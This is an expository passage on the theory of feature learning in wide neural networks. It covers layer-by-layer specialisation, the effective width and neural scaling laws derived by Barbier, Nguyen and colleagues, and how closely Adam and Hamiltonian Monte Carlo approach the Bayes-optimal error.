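With two hidden layers of tanh units, specialisation spreads from the input side to the output side. In the deep-network paper, Barbier and colleagues used d = 200, 100 units per layer and normally distributed readouts. The second layer began to specialise at about n/d² = 2.8, or 112,000 examples, and the first layer did so with fewer examples. In the deep attention networks of the previous section, by contrast, GAMP learned the last layer first.

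The first layer has an advantage because tanh has a linear part. This linear part makes part of the label a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, as if the teacher had only one hidden layer. The readouts in this sum are the entries of W₂ᵀv (up to scaling), where W₂ is the second layer's weight matrix. These entries are approximately normal even if every entry of v is equal, so some first-layer units strongly influence the label and specialise early. The second layer's weights act on the first layer's outputs, so the second layer can specialise only if the learner already has a positive overlap with the first.

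Specialisation also spreads unevenly within the second layer. It starts with the weights that connect the most influential first-layer units to the second-layer units with the largest readouts, and reaches the other weights as n grows. The learner can estimate the product W₂W₁ of the two weight matrices before it can estimate either matrix separately.

This structure adds points where the algorithms can stall. With equal readouts and n/d² = 4, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo started from random weights and stalled at an error of about 0.2, above the Bayes-optimal value. The theory has a solution at this error in which the first layer has specialised and the second has not, and the overlaps measured in the simulation agreed with it. The sampler moved on towards the optimum only for d = 50. At larger d, Adam stopped at the higher error of the universal solution without learning even the first layer.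 Barbier and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

For three or more layers, the theory covers activations without linear or quadratic parts, such as tanh with its linear part removed. All layers then specialise at the same sample size, but the overlap is always lower in deeper layers. Deeper teachers need more examples per layer. Simulations with up to three hidden layers agreed with the predicted errors, but the simulations were small (d = 50 or 30) and started from the teacher's weights.

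### Hidden units of unequal importance

If the readouts vary widely, the weakest units may be impossible to learn from the available data. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated how many units an optimal learner can identify. Their teacher is y = Σ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x) + noise of variance Δ, where the hidden weight vectors wᵢ, which they call features, are orthogonal and have length 1, the squared readouts vᵢ² add up to 1, and σ has no quadratic part.

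The derivation considers one feature at a time:

1. Subtract from each label the optimal estimate of what all the other features contribute.
2. The error of that estimate is nearly the learner's total error ε. Treat it as independent normal noise and add it to the label noise.
3. What remains is a single-index problem with signal vᵢσ(wᵢ·x) and noise variance Δ + ε.

The signal-to-noise ratio for feature i is therefore

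λᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

and its overlap qᵢ is the value of q that maximises

λᵢ g(q) + q + ln(1 − q)

The errors then add up to ε = Σ vᵢ²(g(1) − g(qᵢ)). Since ε appears in every λᵢ, one solves all the equations together.

Near q = 0, g(q) is of order q³ while q + ln(1 − q) is about −q²/2, so q = 0 is always a local maximum, and the overlap can leave it only by jumping to a higher peak. For the third Hermite polynomial, scaled so that g(q) = q³, this happens at λ ≈ 1.46, where the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65. For tanh(2z), whose non-linear part is much weaker, the threshold is λ ≈ 19 and the overlap jumps to about 0.75. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one after another, starting with the one with the largest readout, and each crossing produces a small drop in the error.

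Let k_c be the number of features above the threshold, which Nguyen and Barbier call the effective width. Each feature that the learner has found contributes an error of order d/n, the usual cost of estimating d weights from n examples. Each feature that it has not found contributes an error of order vᵢ². If vᵢ falls off faster than 1/√i, the missing features add no more than the same order as the found ones, and

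ε is of order k_c d/n

Take readouts proportional to 1/i and set all constants to 1. Feature i is learnable if (n/d)/i² is greater than 1. With n/d = 100, this gives about 10 features. Their contribution is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the missing features contribute the sum of 1/i² for i above 10, which is also about 0.1. For a teacher with 100 features, the estimate k_c d/n changes with n as follows:

| n/d | Learnable features k_c | Order of the error, k_c d/n |
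|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.0025 |

For readouts proportional to i^(−b) with b above 1/2, the number of features the learner has found, k_c, grows like (n/d)^(1/(2b)). The error falls like (n/d)^(1/(2b) − 1) until n is about k^(2b) × d, when the learner has found all k features, and like kd/n after that. For b = 1, four times as much data halves the error while the learner is still finding features and quarters it once the learner has found them all.

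The constants can be large, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. For example, with tanh(2z), d = 200, k = 100, Δ = 0.01 and two examples per weight (n/d = 200), the full equations give about 21 learnable features, while the simple rule gives 14.

The derivation is heuristic. Nguyen and Barbier assume that the leftover noise is normally distributed, that each overlap settles to a fixed value, and that a learned feature has almost no overlap with the teacher's other features. They prove only the last of these, and only for equal readouts. The predicted overlaps and errors agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulations at d = 200, but the sampler started with its first k_c weight vectors equal to the teacher's and the rest random. The simulations therefore test the predicted overlaps and errors for a given k_c, but not k_c itself or what an algorithm could find without the teacher's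 weights.

With two hidden layers, the readouts matter much less. Nguyen and Barbier assume an activation without linear or quadratic parts and adapt the deep-network formula, which is also heuristic. The optimal learner then learns nothing until n is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. At that point it finds the first layer and the strongest second-layer units in a single jump. With more data, the error is of order k₁d/n for any readouts, because every second-layer unit depends on all k₁d first-layer weights.

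### How closely Adam follows the optimum

Nguyen and Barbier trained one-layer students with Adam, this time from random weights. The teacher had d = 200, k = 100, tanh(2z) units, readouts proportional to 1/i and noise variance 0.01. They varied the student's width and averaged over nine runs.

At two examples per weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than one with all 100 units. The extra units fitted noise because the data could not determine their features. As the width increased, the test error first fell roughly like 1/width, then rose past a critical width. Students with a width close to k_c avoided this overfitting. Their error fell with n at about the same rates as the Bayes-optimal error, first like 1/√n and later like 1/n. The results were similar for readouts proportional to i^(−1.2).

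Choosing the width from the theory requires knowing how quickly the teacher's readouts fall off. The researchers knew this because they built the teacher, but for real data one would have to estimate it. A grid search over ten widths worked without this information.

A small gap remained at the weakest features. At large n, where an optimal learner finds all 100 features, Adam missed about five of them. The missing features leave an error of only about 0.00003, but this error does not shrink with n, so it eventually dominates and the measured error falls more slowly than 1/n. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether the cause was a barrier for efficient algorithms or their own training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

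They conjecture that Adam learns each feature as the optimal learner does, but at a higher threshold. If the two thresholds differ by a constant factor, the rates stay the same and only the constants change. But the factor may not stay constant at large d. Nguyen and Barbier point out that when σ is the third Hermite polynomial, finding a feature at high noise is equivalent to the noisy three-way array problem of an earlier section. In that problem, the best known efficient algorithms need a signal that exceeds the information-theoretic threshold by a factor that grows like d^(1/4). For d = 200 this factor is less than 4, so experiments of this size can hardly distinguish it from a constant.
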